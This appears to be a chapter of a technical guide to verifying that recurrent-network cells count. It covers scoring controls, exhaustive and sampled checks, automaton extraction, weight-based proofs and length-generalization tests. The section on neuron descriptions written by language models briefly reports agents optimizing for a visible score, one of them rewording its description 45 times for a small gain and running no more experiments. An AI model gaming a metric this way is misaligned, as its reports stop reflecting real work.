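Another useful check is to compare each trace with the count from a different sequence of the same length. On random 100-letter strings of a's and b's, a perfect counter of a's has an R² of 1 with the right string and 0.89 with the wrong one, because the number of a's grows at about the same rate in both. A cell that only tracks position scores the same with either string, so only the difference between the two scores is evidence that a cell follows the letters of its own string.

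### Untrained networks and hand-built counters

Untrained and hand-built networks can also serve as controls for the scoring procedure itself.

Sellam and colleagues ran their search on an untrained copy of the English–German network and found that units with high correlations appeared only in the trained network. But a classifier that used all 1,000 units together could detect full stops well even from the untrained network, though it did badly on almost all the higher-level features. A random network passes on some information about its input without having learned anything, so a score from a whole layer needs a comparison with an untrained network even more than a score from one cell does.

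For counting, however, an untrained LSTM is a weak control. Its initial weights are usually small, so its forget gates start near 0.5, and a cell loses 99.9 percent of what it held after ten steps. Such a network can't count to 50. A stricter control shuffles the trained network's weights but keeps the biases of its forget gates, so that its cells still change slowly.

Units with high scores can also fail a follow-up test. Sellam and colleagues applied their character-swapping test to the units that best predicted the current depth of nested parentheses. Those units distinguished changes of depth from other changes no better than randomly chosen units did. For the simpler hypothesis that units detect parentheses, the same test clearly separated the selected units from the random ones.

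The hand-built networks in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs* provide the opposite control. One of them reads strings of a, b, c and d and checks for four ordered pairs of letters, such as an a somewhere before a b. It has seven counter cells. Four each count one letter, and the other three count the b's, c's and d's that complete a pair. After "aaabbc", the seven cells hold 3, 2, 1, 0, 2, 1 and 0 steps.

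This network is a demanding test because two of its cells keep similar counts. One counts all the b's, and the other counts only those after the first a. The counts differ by the few b's before that a, so on random strings of 100 letters, each cell's function would predict the other cell with an R² of about 0.97.

In the published weights, the cell that counts b's after an a has an input gate that opens to just 0.98 when the string has had only one a so far, so each b adds slightly less than a full step. With an error limit of half a count, the cell would pass until about the 28th such b. Grouping the step sizes by the number of a's read would reveal the problem immediately.

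The paper also tests its simplest network, whose single cell holds the number of a's minus the number of b's, with the gates set slightly below 1 so that the cell leaks. With the gates at 0.982, the cell averaged −0.009 at the points where the letters balanced and it should have held 0. That average is only 2 percent of a step, but the network misclassified about 10 percent of the test strings. A signed average can understate the errors because positive and negative ones cancel. Only 0.2 percent of the answers were wrong with the gates at 0.998, and none were wrong at 0.999. Running the scoring procedure on each version shows how small a leak it can detect.

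### Descriptions written by language models

In work on transformers, language models now often both propose what a unit does and score the proposal. Researchers at OpenAI introduced this approach in 2023. *Automated Interpretability* (Atkinson and Feucht, 2024) describes how a model receives a text with one neuron's activation at each token and writes a short explanation of what the neuron responds to. Another model reads only the explanation and predicts the activations, and the score is the correlation between the predicted and true values. Most scores were low. *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025) reports that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL scored at least 0.8.

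The predicted activations were on a scale from 0 to 10, which is too coarse for a counter. If a cell counts up to 100, each level covers about ten counts. A model that always chose the right level would have an R² of about 0.99 without distinguishing 41 from 44.

The choice of score matters because many scores don't fall when a correct description is made too narrow or too broad. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) tested 18 measures for this, and only five passed, including ordinary correlation. The common practice of looking only at the inputs that activate a unit most strongly failed. In the paper's example, a unit that responds to pets gets a perfect score for the description "animal" with this method, because every picture that activates it shows an animal. Similarly, the highest values of a cell that counts up along a line all occur at the ends of long lines,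 so "the end of a long line" would pass as a description of it.

Correlation passed these tests on labels that are mostly yes or no, but it is less sensitive to errors in a running count. One of the tests removes half of the correct labels at random. If we do the same to the events of a position tracker, so that it counts only about half the characters, R² over 100 steps falls only from 1 to 0.94. Comparing the changes from step to step, or the exact counts, would reveal the missing half. Oikarinen and colleagues also advise scoring a description on data that was not used to write it.

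Newer systems use agents, which are language models that run experiments and revise their descriptions over several rounds. In *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026) had an agent write 12 texts that should activate a feature and 12 similar ones that should not, then use the results to improve its description. They ranked the original and revised descriptions using seven measures. A revised description came first for 64 percent of features with GPT-4o mini, 79 percent with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83 percent with Claude 4 Sonnet.

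Those figures are less impressive than they look, because each original was compared with up to four revisions. Even if an original and its four revisions were equally good, one of the revisions would come first 80 percent of the time. A fairer test would be to pick the best revision using some texts and compare it with the original on others.

The same system guards better against chance when it searches for features. It tests every feature for a difference between groups of texts and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. This method sorts the N p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times q/N, and accepts the features up to that point. If the tests are independent, on average at most a fraction q of the accepted features are false positives. The system also requires the difference to be large. A search for counters needs this second condition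 even more, because in a large dataset a very weak correlation with position can be statistically significant.

Language models do better when the right answer is known and the job is to work out the mechanism. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) gave agents 84 small transformers whose mechanisms were known from their underlying programs. The tasks included counting, sorting and computing the running fraction of x's in a string. For each of 163 components, the agent recorded some activations, proposed a role, wrote down what result would refute it, and ran code to test it. The best agent chose the right one of five role labels for 79 percent of components, while always choosing the most common label would have been right for 44 percent. The agent that was best at identifying whole tasks got 83 percent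 of them right.

The written explanations of single components were weaker, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger models usually started from a sensible hypothesis and more often failed later, with incomplete test plans, code that crashed, or questions they left open. GPT-5.4 wrote the soundest plans, but only 52 percent of its code runs finished without an error.

*NeuronScope* (2026) uses one agent to describe a neuron and another to split the description into separate conditions. The first agent's instructions state that a neuron's activation can depend only on earlier words, which is the prefix property. Splitting suits a neuron that responds to several unrelated things, but it could divide a counter's description into "early in the line" and "late in the line" and lose the steady change between them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*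 (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains a system to describe a model's activations in words without labelled examples. For a counter, someone would still have to turn that description into a function that predicts a number at each step.

Agents that can see their score tend to optimize for it. In *Automating interpretability with agents*, Parkhamchuk and Payne first checked 50 descriptions from Delphi, a widely used automatic tool, by hand and rejected 19. Delphi had described one feature as detecting "short substrings", but the feature responded to tokens ending in "u". Parkhamchuk and Payne then built an agent that could test its own hypotheses. On 27 features, the agent averaged 81.6 percent and Delphi 83.8 percent, while human experts who had carefully investigated the same features scored only 67.6 percent.

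The experts' descriptions were often more complete, but the scoring model handled them badly. One feature responded to "so far", "thus far" and "to date". On one measure, an expert's description that covered all three phrases scored 59 percent, while Delphi's, which mentioned only "so far", scored 97.5 percent. In another case, the agent reworded its description 45 times in a row, gaining about two percentage points, and did no further experiments.

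The hypothesis that a cell is a counter can be scored without a scoring model. The language model can write the hypothesis as a program instead of a sentence, and the program's output can be compared directly with the cell's value at each step, on text the agent has never seen.

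## Checking every possible input and searching for counterexamples

A cell can match its hypothesis function at every step of a dataset and still fail on a string that the dataset happens to lack. If the alphabet is small and the strings are short, a researcher can rule this out by running the network on every possible input. A proof from the network's weights can cover even more. These are different claims, and they need different evidence:

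| Claim about the cell | Evidence needed | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| It matches at every step of a dataset | one pass over the dataset | every string outside the dataset |
| It matches on every string up to a given length | one update per string | longer strings and new symbols |
| It matches on every string that meets stated conditions | a proof from the weights | strings that break the conditions |

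### Every string of up to 14 letters

The four-cell copying network that Shi and colleagues trained reads only a's and b's, so we can check every string up to a given length to see whether cell 1 holds the negative of the string's length. There are 2^L strings of length L, so there are 1,022 strings of one to nine letters and 32,766 of one to 14.

The network was trained on 2,500 randomly drawn strings of up to nine letters. Only 1,022 such strings exist, but random drawing repeats some and misses others. If every string was equally likely, about 90 never appeared in training. If the researchers chose each string's length first, with all nine lengths equally likely, about 400 never appeared, nearly all of them eight or nine letters long. Shi and colleagues don't report how many unseen strings of up to 14 letters they tested, though testing all of them would take only a few seconds today.

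Because of the prefix property, the state after "abba" can be computed from the state after "abb" with one update. Covering all the strings therefore takes 32,766 updates, instead of the 425,986 needed to run each string from the beginning.

```
to_do = [("", starting state, count 0, wrong = no)]
while to_do is not empty:
    take the first (string, state, count, wrong) from to_do
    for letter in a, b:
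        new_state = R(letter, state)
        new_count = count + 1
        error     = (cell 1 of new_state − OFFSET) / SCALE − new_count
        new_wrong = (size of error > 0.5)
        keep the largest error seen at this length
        if new_wrong and not wrong:
            record string + letter, cell value, new_count, error
        if new_count < 14:
            add (string + letter, new_state, new_count, new_wrong) to to_do
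```

For this cell, `OFFSET` is about 0 and `SCALE` is about −1, and the researcher fixes both before the check. Testing a different hypothesis requires changing only the line that computes `new_count`. Because the network reads its input backwards, the researcher has to reverse the recorded strings. The set of all strings up to a given length doesn't need reversing, since it already contains the reverse of each of its strings.

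The program records a string as an exception only if the cell was still right one letter earlier. Otherwise a single error would add many longer strings to the list. For example, 2,046 longer strings of up to 14 letters begin with "abba", and a cell that loses count at the final "a" of "abba" is likely to be wrong on most of them. The program checks strings in order of length, so it finds the shortest exceptions first, and these are usually the easiest to understand.

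The largest error at each length is worth recording even if the search finds no counterexamples. A cell that is never off by more than 0.05 passes with a wide margin, while one that is off by 0.49 at length 14 passes but could fail at length 15 or on a computer that rounds differently.

So far the check covers only the reading phase. To test whether cell 1 also counts back to zero, the program has to let the network write its answer to every string, which takes another 458,752 updates if all the answers have the right length.

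An exhaustive check doesn't cover strings longer than its length limit, such as the 28 b's that this network copied as 27. Checking every string of up to 28 letters would have caught that error and taken 537 million updates, which is feasible for four cells. But each extra letter doubles the number of updates, and checking every string of up to 50 letters would take 2 × 10^15.

The check also has to compare the cell itself with the hypothesis, because different mechanisms can produce the same correct outputs. In *Same behavior, different mechanism*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained 30 gated recurrent networks to track whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. All 30 reached 100 percent accuracy, but the smallest group of units that carried the answer contained two units in ten networks, three in nineteen and four in one.

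### Sampling when there are too many inputs

Enumeration quickly becomes impractical with a larger vocabulary. With 10,000 words, there are 10^12 three-word sequences, 10^16 four-word sequences and 10^20 five-word sequences. At a billion updates per second, which is generous for a full-size network, checking them would take 17 minutes, 116 days and about 3,200 years, respectively.

The researcher can still run a narrower exhaustive check by saving the network's state at 1,000 places in a text and trying every word in the vocabulary as the next word at each place. This takes ten million updates and would expose a word that a supposed position tracker fails to count, though only in those 1,000 contexts.

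For whole sequences the usual substitute is random sampling. Suppose the cell fails on a fraction p of all sequences. The chance that N independent draws contain no failure is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 0.05 gives the largest p that a clean sample leaves plausible:

```
(1 − p)^N = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N) ≈ −ln(0.05) / N ≈ 3/N
```

If the cell fails on none of 10,000 sampled sequences, the researcher can say with 95 percent confidence that it fails on at most about 0.03 percent of sequences. If it fails on one, the bound rises to about 4.7/N, where N is the number of sequences sampled, not the number of steps.

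Random sampling can easily miss a rare exception. If the copying network failed on just one of the 16,384 strings of length 14, a test of 1,000 random strings would have only a 6 percent chance of including it. Raising that chance to 95 percent would take about 49,000 draws, three times the number of strings.

He and colleagues prove a general limit that includes this rule. For a claim about a network's mechanism, they define D\* as the average information one trial provides against the closest mechanism for which the claim is false. Keeping the error probability at or below α requires at least log(1/α)/D\* trials on average. If the claim is "the failure rate is below p" and the cell never fails, D\* is −ln(1 − p), or roughly p. With α = 0.05, the limit is therefore about 3/p trials, the same as above. For the claim "the cell never fails", D\* is 0 because a mechanism that makes the claim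 false can have a failure rate arbitrarily close to zero, so no number of random draws can establish the claim.

The 3/N bound also holds only for the distribution the samples came from, and only if those samples were not used to choose the network. In a 2016 study, Kyle Gorman and Richard Sproat trained a recurrent network to write out numbers as words. It made no errors on a development set of 2.2 million examples, so the formula would limit its error rate to about one in 730,000. The network still made occasional errors on a separate test set of 240,000 examples, perhaps because researchers normally use a development set to decide which version of a network to keep.

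### Searching for strings that break the hypothesis

A directed search looks for failures where they are likely. A simple version extends only the prefixes with the largest errors, such as the worst 100 at each length. With a two-letter alphabet, this reaches length 100 in about 20,000 updates. The search may find a long string on which small errors add up, which rarely happens on random strings because their errors partly cancel. If it finds nothing, the researcher can't calculate a bound on the failure rate like 3/N, because the strings are not a random sample.

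Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, developed a more systematic search. They start from a trained network that accepts or rejects strings, and look for a finite-state automaton that does the same. To build it they use L\*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L\* needs a teacher that can answer two kinds of question:

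- Does this string belong to the language? The network answers by accepting or rejecting it.
- Is this automaton correct? If not, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string on which the automaton is wrong.

Nobody knows how to check exactly whether a proposed automaton is correct for a real network. Weiss and colleagues approximate the check by dividing the network's state space into regions and treating all the states in a region as one. They start with a single region. A program then explores the regions and the proposed automaton side by side, one letter at a time, and looks for two kinds of conflict.

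If the network accepts a string that the automaton rejects, or the reverse, that string is a counterexample. The other conflict arises when two strings lead to the same region but to different states of the automaton. There must then be some continuation that the automaton accepts from one state and rejects from the other. The program appends it to both strings and runs the extended strings through the network. If the network disagrees with the automaton on either one, that string is a counterexample. If the network agrees on both, the region was too coarse, so the program splits it in two and starts again.

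Every counterexample found this way is real, because the network has classified the string. But the search can end too early. In one of 54 experiments on randomly generated languages, the program accepted an automaton with only two states that matched the network poorly. In 36 of the 54, it recovered exactly the language the network was trained on.

Recognizing balanced brackets requires counting nesting depth. The networks tested on this task had perfectly learned about 44,600 training strings over an alphabet of 26 letters and two brackets. A finite-state automaton can count depth only up to a fixed limit, because it needs a separate state for each depth. Each automaton that L\* proposed was right up to some depth, and each counterexample raised that depth by one. Within 400 seconds, the directed search reached depth 8 for both a GRU and an LSTM. Random sampling reached depths of only 2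 and 3, unsurprisingly, since a random string of 20 symbols from this alphabet contains 1.4 brackets on average.

The search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, despite its perfect training score. In another test, an LSTM trained to recognise simple email addresses made no errors on 40,000 training strings and 2,000 test strings. The search found in under two seconds that it accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. A random sampler found no mistake in 400 seconds. Weiss and colleagues call such cases "annoyingly frequent".

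When a network has learned something more complicated than the intended language, the extraction tends to run out of time. For the email network, L\* had proposed an automaton with 134 states after three minutes, and that automaton did hardly better than chance on the training strings. Such a result is a useful warning about the network, but it doesn't give a readable description of what the network does.

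To test a suspected counter with this method, one can replace the automaton with the hypothesis function. If counts stop at 100, the function is itself an automaton with 101 states. A conflict then means either that the cell is off by more than the allowed error or that two strings with different counts have reached the same region. In the second case, the program can use the conflict to choose which continuations to try instead of trying all of them.

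### Turning a network into a program

The hypothesis that a cell is a counter usually comes from a person who has looked at traces. Michaud, Liao and colleagues (2024) tried to produce such hypotheses automatically in *Opening the AI black box*, using MIPS, a system that converts a trained recurrent network into a short Python program.

The method first searches for the smallest network that makes no errors on a test batch of 65,536 samples. It then rescales and rotates the network's state to make the weights as simple as possible without changing the outputs. Next, it records the hidden states and checks whether they form a few tight clusters, which it treats as bits, or lie on a regular grid, which it treats as whole numbers. Finally, it searches for short formulas that give the next bits or numbers from the current ones and the input.

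The grid step recovers a counter's scale and offset without any information about what it counts. Suppose a unit takes the values 1.7, 3.2, 6.2 and 7.7. The differences between them are all multiples of 1.5, so the values are 0.2 + 1.5k with k = 1, 2, 4 and 5. When the values are noisy, the program accepts small remainders and chooses the grid that gives the shortest description of the data.

The benchmark had 62 tasks on lists of 10 or 20 numbers, and a recurrent network had learned each task with perfect test accuracy. MIPS produced a correct program for 32 of them. GPT-4 Turbo, then OpenAI's latest model, wrote correct programs for 30 after seeing examples. MIPS solved 13 tasks that GPT-4 Turbo did not. A single hidden unit was enough for 16 of the 62 tasks.

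On counting tasks, MIPS found programs for the running sum and for whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even, but it failed on the running count of even numbers, on balanced parentheses, and on whether the number of items read is odd or even. Michaud and colleagues give two main reasons for failures across the benchmark. In some networks, the states lie near a grid but noise puts a few entries in the wrong place, so the search for a formula finds nothing. Other networks, including those that output the most frequent number so far, store quantities that vary continuously.

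One of the extracted programs adds binary numbers using a carry bit. The researchers used Dafny, a language for writing programs with machine-checked proofs, to prove that the program correctly adds binary numbers of any length. The proof doesn't cover the network. The evidence that the network does the same thing comes from test samples, so that claim is still limited to the dataset. For lists of ten pairs of bits, there are 4^10, or about a million, possible inputs, so comparing the program and the network on all of them would take little computation.

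### How hard the general problem is

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that no program can decide, for every ReLU network and every automaton proposed as a hypothesis about it, whether the two always agree. The proof concerns networks and automata that assign a number to each string, as a language model assigns probabilities.

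Their proof uses the halting problem: no algorithm can determine, for every computer program, whether it will ever stop. For any program, they construct a ReLU network that simulates it and whose output differs from that of a simple automaton only if the program stops. A method that could always compare networks with automata would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such method exists. Earlier work that they cite proved the same for comparing two ReLU networks.

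The construction needs numbers of unlimited precision, so it doesn't apply to networks on real computers. A real network has finitely many states, so in principle a program could go through them all. But even the four-cell copying network's state contains eight 32-bit numbers, four in c and four in h, which allows up to 2^256 combinations.

Limiting the length of the strings makes the problem solvable but not easy. Marzouk and de la Higuera prove that, even with a one-letter alphabet, the problem is EXP-hard when the limit is written in binary, which means that no algorithm can always finish in a time that grows only as a power of the problem's size. With one letter, checking every string up to length one million takes a million updates, although the limit takes only 20 binary digits to write.

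When a network's probabilities for all strings add up to 1, it is NP-hard to decide whether any string up to a given length gets a probability that differs from the automaton's by more than a chosen amount. This means the problem is at least as hard as a large class of search problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The result also holds for LSTMs, GRUs and networks of finite precision.

These theorems concern the worst case, and their proofs rely on networks and automata designed to be difficult. A particular trained network may be much easier to check, especially if the claim is only about one cell.

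### Proving a count from the weights

For a well-behaved LSTM cell, a short argument can cover far more strings than any enumeration. The input to the forget gate is W_f x_t + U_f h_{t−1} + b_f. Every number in h lies between −1 and 1, so the absolute value of the middle term is at most the sum of the absolute values of the cell's recurrent weights in U_f. If that sum is 2 and the other two terms add up to at least 12 for every word, the gate's input is at least 10 whatever the network has read.

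Suppose the same holds for the input gate, and that the candidate's input is always at least 4. The forget and input gates are then at least 0.999955 and the candidate is at least 0.99933, so each item adds between 0.99928 and 1. A cell that starts at 0 can never exceed the number of items read, n. Let e_n be the amount by which it falls short. At each step the cell loses at most 0.0000454 of its contents and receives at most 0.000716 too little:

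```
e_n ≤ e_{n−1} + 0.0000454 (n − 1) + 0.000716
e_n ≤ 0.0000227 n (n − 1) + 0.000716 n
```

The second line follows from the first by induction. Its error bound stays below 0.5 up to n = 133, so the cell gives the right count, after rounding, for every sequence of up to 133 items. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, that is about 10^532 sequences, but the researcher only had to check the gate inputs for 10,000 words.

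Trained networks will often fail to meet these conditions even if the cell counts well. With 100 units and recurrent weights of 0.1 each, the sum is 10, and the remaining terms would have to reach 20 to give the same guarantee. The bound also assumes that every unit in h takes its most harmful value at once, which may never happen. A tighter proof has to show which states the network can reach, which requires understanding the other units too.

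### AlgZoo

In January 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, released *AlgZoo*, a collection of tiny networks for testing how completely anyone can understand a trained network. It contains recurrent networks and transformers with 8 to 1,408 weights. ARC has spent the most time on a family of ReLU networks that read a list of numbers and report the position of the second largest. Checking every possible input is impossible even for a list of two, because the inputs are real numbers.

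| Units | Length of list | Weights | Accuracy | Understood? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 10 | all but about 1 in 13,000 | yes |
| 4 | 3 | 32 | 98.5% | more or less |
| 16 | 10 | 432 | 95.3% | no |

In the largest of the three, two units work almost independently of the others. After rescaling, their weights are close to 0, 1 and −1, which gives these updates:

```
new unit 2 = max(0, unit 2 + unit 4)
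new unit 4 = max(0, x − unit 2 − unit 4)
```

The two units sum to the running maximum M, which is the largest number so far, or 0 if no number has been positive. Both units start at 0, so their sum is correct before the network reads the first number. If the sum is M before the network reads x, unit 2 becomes M and unit 4 becomes max(0, x − M). Their new sum is the larger of M and x, which is the new running maximum. By induction, the sum is correct for lists of any length.

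| Input | Unit 2 | Unit 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

So unit 2 alone holds the running maximum, with a delay of one step. A proof that a unit counts would have the same form, with "add 1" in place of "take the larger". But the trained weights are close to, but not exactly, 0, 1 and −1, and ARC has not worked out how large the resulting errors can get.

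Three more units fit the same scheme. Unit 7 holds roughly the running maximum minus the latest number. Units 6 and 1 hold similar differences, but with one recent number left out of the maximum. This helps with the task because leaving out the largest number makes the second largest the maximum. ARC built a 22-unit network by hand that computes all ten of these maxima and gets 99 percent of lists right. The trained network has only 16 units, and most of the remaining 11 have many strong connections, so ARC could not match them with the hand-built network's units.

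In replies to the post, Keane reported that setting all the inputs to 0 except the two largest raised the network's accuracy to 100 percent, so its mistakes come from interference by the smaller numbers. Switching off almost any unit hurt accuracy badly. Keane also used the fact that a ReLU network is linear as long as the same units stay above 0. For lists with just two nonzero numbers, the pattern of active units is predictable, and the steps after the second nonzero number combine into a single matrix, which differs for each arrangement of the two positions. Keane was unsure whether this analysis met ARC's brief, and it leaves out the smaller numbers that cause the errors.

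### How much explanation is enough

By ARC's demanding standard, an explanation should let us estimate a network's accuracy from its weights, without running it on sample inputs. The explanation of the ten-weight network meets this standard. The plane of possible inputs divides into six wedges, and in each wedge the difference between the network's two outputs is a linear formula. In four wedges, the weights ensure that the difference has the right sign. In the other two, the formula's two coefficients agree to within one part in 2^11, so the network's dividing line differs slightly from the correct one. The sliver between the two lines covers about 1/(2π × 2^11) of the plane, or 1 in 13,000, which is very close to the measured error rate. Confirming that rate by sampling would take tens of thousands of lists.

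One way ARC judges such estimates is to compare their accuracy with that of random sampling for the same amount of computing. For the 432-weight network, testing 10,000 random lists gives the network's accuracy to within about 0.2 percentage points. This takes about 29 million multiplications, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. ARC would consider it a major breakthrough to match this accuracy from the weights with the same amount of computing, and has posed it as an open challenge.

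The other way, surprise accounting, adds up in bits the lucky facts that the explanation relies on. For the ten-weight network, the signs and sizes of the weights account for 14 bits, the comparisons of coefficients in four wedges for 4, and the two near-equalities for 11 each, for a total of 40. ARC considers a network fully understood if this total is no larger than the number of bits of selection that training applied to the weights, and it seems plausible that this network meets that condition. The same case-by-case method would fail for deeper networks because the number of regions grows exponentially.

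ARC is looking for alternatives to sampling because some failures are too rare to sample. If runs are the only evidence, showing that a system fails less than once in a billion cases takes about three billion runs without a failure. ARC hopes eventually to estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe, and to train the model until that estimate is acceptably low. In 2025, ARC's *Competing with sampling* introduced the conjecture behind this plan, that some method that reasons from a network's structure can always do at least as well as sampling.

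*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) makes progress on a simpler case. Its method tracks how each layer transforms the distribution of its inputs, and it beats sampling on wide feed-forward networks. Those networks have random weights and no recurrence, so the result doesn't settle the challenge for a trained recurrent network with 16 units.

ARC's standard is higher than most users need for a claim about a counter. An engineer who wants to know whether a line-length cell resets at every line break doesn't have to predict the whole network's accuracy. An accuracy estimate can also be right by chance, which is why ARC wants methods to match sampling on average over many networks. We also learn something definite about the network from the induction about units 2 and 4, even though ARC considers its own explanation incomplete.

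A partial explanation may omit whatever causes the failures. In the 432-weight network, the running maximum is the easy part, and it doesn't explain why almost 5 percent of the answers are wrong.

He et al. take a less demanding approach that works on much larger models. They test one claim at a time, for example that some set of at most three components carries the answer, and run experiments until the chance of wrongly asserting the claim is below a fixed level. In language models of up to 7.6 billion weights, they certified 220 of 223 such claims. Each certificate has a known error rate, but it covers only the claim tested and the inputs used to test it.

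## Testing on longer inputs, other datasets and retrained networks

A cell can match its hypothesis function on a whole dataset, and on every short string, and still go wrong on a longer line or a different kind of text. The researcher can test for this by changing the inputs. They can also train the same network again, to see whether it develops such a cell a second time. Failures under these changes mean different things:

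| Change | What a failure suggests | What may still be true |
|---|---|---|
| Longer inputs of the same kind | the steps are not quite equal, or the cell leaks or reaches a ceiling | the cell counts accurately up to some length |
| Inputs from another source | the cell follows something that went along with the count in the old data | the cell predicts the count in the old data |
| Same network, new random start | training does not always produce such a cell | the original cell is a counter |

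When the network gives a wrong answer, the error may come from the layers that read the cell rather than from the cell itself. The researcher should therefore measure the cell's error directly on the new inputs and note where it first exceeds the limit.

### Strings longer than the training data

Weiss and colleagues trained their LSTM and GRU on a^n b^n with n up to 100. The LSTM classified strings correctly up to n = 256. Beyond that it rejected a^n b^n and accepted strings with one b too many, until the error grew further. If the cause was that the cell's steps up and down differed in size, a difference of less than half a percent would have been enough. At n = 1,000 the network's answer was wrong, but the plotted cell values still clearly showed counting.

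The GRU made mistakes within its training range. It accepted strings with one extra b for n above 38 and with two extra b's for n above 97, but it still accepted correct strings up to n = 198. So its count had become imprecise, whereas the LSTM's had shifted by one. The GRU's training data contained few near misses, because the researchers made most wrong strings by drawing the numbers of a's and b's independently, so only about one in 100 would have had exactly one extra b.

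The LSTM and GRU trained on a^n b^n c^n with n up to 50. The LSTM was right up to n = 100, then also began to accept strings with an extra b, and above n = 120 it rejected correct strings. The GRU accepted a string with 9 a's, 10 b's and 12 c's, and it rejected correct strings for n above 63.

Weiss and colleagues also tested both networks on 1,000 random strings per language, many of them wrong by only one or two letters. The LSTM scored 100 percent on a^n b^n and 98.6 percent on a^n b^n c^n, and the GRU scored 87.0 and 86.9 percent. In this test n went up to about 200. The LSTM would not have had a perfect score on a^n b^n in a test up to n = 400, which would have included many strings that it got wrong. A perfect score only shows that the count works over the lengths tested.

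The copying network of Shi and colleagues was also off by one, turning 28 b's into 27. Its cell returned to zero too early, whereas the cell in the LSTM of Weiss and colleagues returned to zero too late.

Networks of the same design can fail at very different lengths. For *Counting in Language with RNNs*, the researchers trained 20 networks of each type on a^n b^n with n up to 10, then raised n until each network failed:

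| Network | Average largest n | Best network |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 2 cells | 19.3 | 32 |
| LSTM with peepholes, 2 cells | 18.0 | 433 |
| GRU, 2 units | 5.2 | 40 |
| GRU, 3 units | 10.6 | 30 |

Peepholes are extra connections that feed the cell values directly to the gates. The researchers left two of the 20 peephole networks out of the table because they would have distorted the averages. Those two were still correct at n = 100,000, where testing stopped (another passage says only that n exceeded 10,000). The other figures are somewhat high because the researchers tested each network repeatedly during training and kept its best result.

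The paper concludes that one of the two exceptional networks has solved the task. The test can't establish that for every n, but it shows that the steps up and down differ by at most about one part in 100,000. Any leak could be at most about one part in ten billion per step, because its effect grows with the square of n. The largest 32-bit floating-point number below 1 is about 0.99999994, which would leak too much, so the forget gate must have been exactly 1 unless other weights compensated for a leak.

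### Bracket strings of 1,000 symbols

Suzgun and colleagues trained LSTMs on balanced strings of 2 to 50 brackets and tested them on strings of 52 to 100. Nine of ten networks made no mistakes and the tenth made one. Suzgun and colleagues took this as evidence of "unbounded" counting. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2022), in *Exploring the Long-Term Generalization of Counting Behavior in RNNs*, repeated the training with networks that had a single cell or unit and added a test on 100 strings of 1,000 brackets.

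| Network | Strings of 52–100 correct | Average first error in strings of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 100% | position 917 |
| ReLU | 74% | position 872 |
| GRU | 92.5% | position 472 |

Each row covers ten networks, but the ReLU row shows the best ten of 30 runs, because many ReLU networks never learned the task. One ReLU network got 4 percent of the 1,000-bracket strings right. None of the other networks got any right, so the claim of unbounded counting doesn't hold for LSTMs trained this way.

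These figures probably overstate how long the cells count accurately. At each step the network only has to determine whether a closing bracket can come next, which depends on whether the depth is 0. An error of 5 at a depth of 50 has no effect on the answer. Comparing the cell's value with the true depth would reveal such an error long before the network's first wrong answer.

El-Naggar and colleagues then built a second dataset. Each string repeats a block of j opening brackets followed by j closing ones, up to a length of 2,000. For j = 500, the depth should return to 0 at position 1,000. Most LSTMs failed shortly before that, as if they had reached 0 too early. Most ReLU networks failed at position 1,000, where their count was still above 0. The GRUs failed soon after the closing brackets began, because their steps down were relatively large when the count was high.

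The paper infers that the LSTMs' steps down were larger than their steps up. A leak would also make the count return to 0 early, but comparing different values of j can distinguish the two faults. By position 1,000, every string with j = 10 or j = 500 contains 500 brackets of each type, so unequal steps alone would cause the same total error in both. A leak does more damage at greater depth, and the LSTMs did better when j was small, which suggests that leaking contributed. The paper also reports that few LSTMs had any gate that had reached the end of its range.

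Strings with a small j also help separate input length from the size of the count, which usually increase together. A string of 2,000 brackets with j = 10 is 40 times longer than any in the training data, but its depth never exceeds 10, well within the range seen in training. If a cell fails on such a string, the size of the count can't be the reason.

A network's loss (the error measure that training tries to reduce) on short validation strings is a limited guide to its accuracy on long ones. This loss accounted for about half of the variation in where LSTMs made their first error (R² = 0.51), and for less in GRUs (R² = 0.22) and ReLU networks (R² = 0.09). Further training didn't fix the errors on long strings.

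### Why training rarely produces an exact counter

For the simplest recurrent network, the weights that count exactly are known. El-Naggar, Madhyastha and Weyde (2023), in *Theoretical Conditions and Empirical Failure of Bracket Counting on Long Sequences*, consider a single unit without gates or any squashing function:

```
h_t = U h_{t−1} + a    at an opening bracket
h_t = U h_{t−1} + b    at a closing bracket
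```

The unit starts at 0 and must be at 0 if and only if it has read equally many brackets of each type. They prove that this requires U = 1 and b = −a. The string "()" must end at 0, so b = −Ua. The strings "(())" and "()()" must also end at 0, and setting their final values equal gives b − a = U(b − a) after simplifying, so either U = 1 or a = b. If a = b, then U would have to be −1, and "((" would also end at 0 despite its unequal counts. Therefore U = 1 and b = −a. Conversely, with these weights the unit always holds a times the difference between the two counts.

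In their experiments, training brought the weights close to these values but not exactly to them. Ten networks were trained on strings of eight brackets to recognise a surplus of opening brackets. They classified every training string correctly, but their accuracy on strings of 50 brackets ranged from 78.7 to 98.0 percent.

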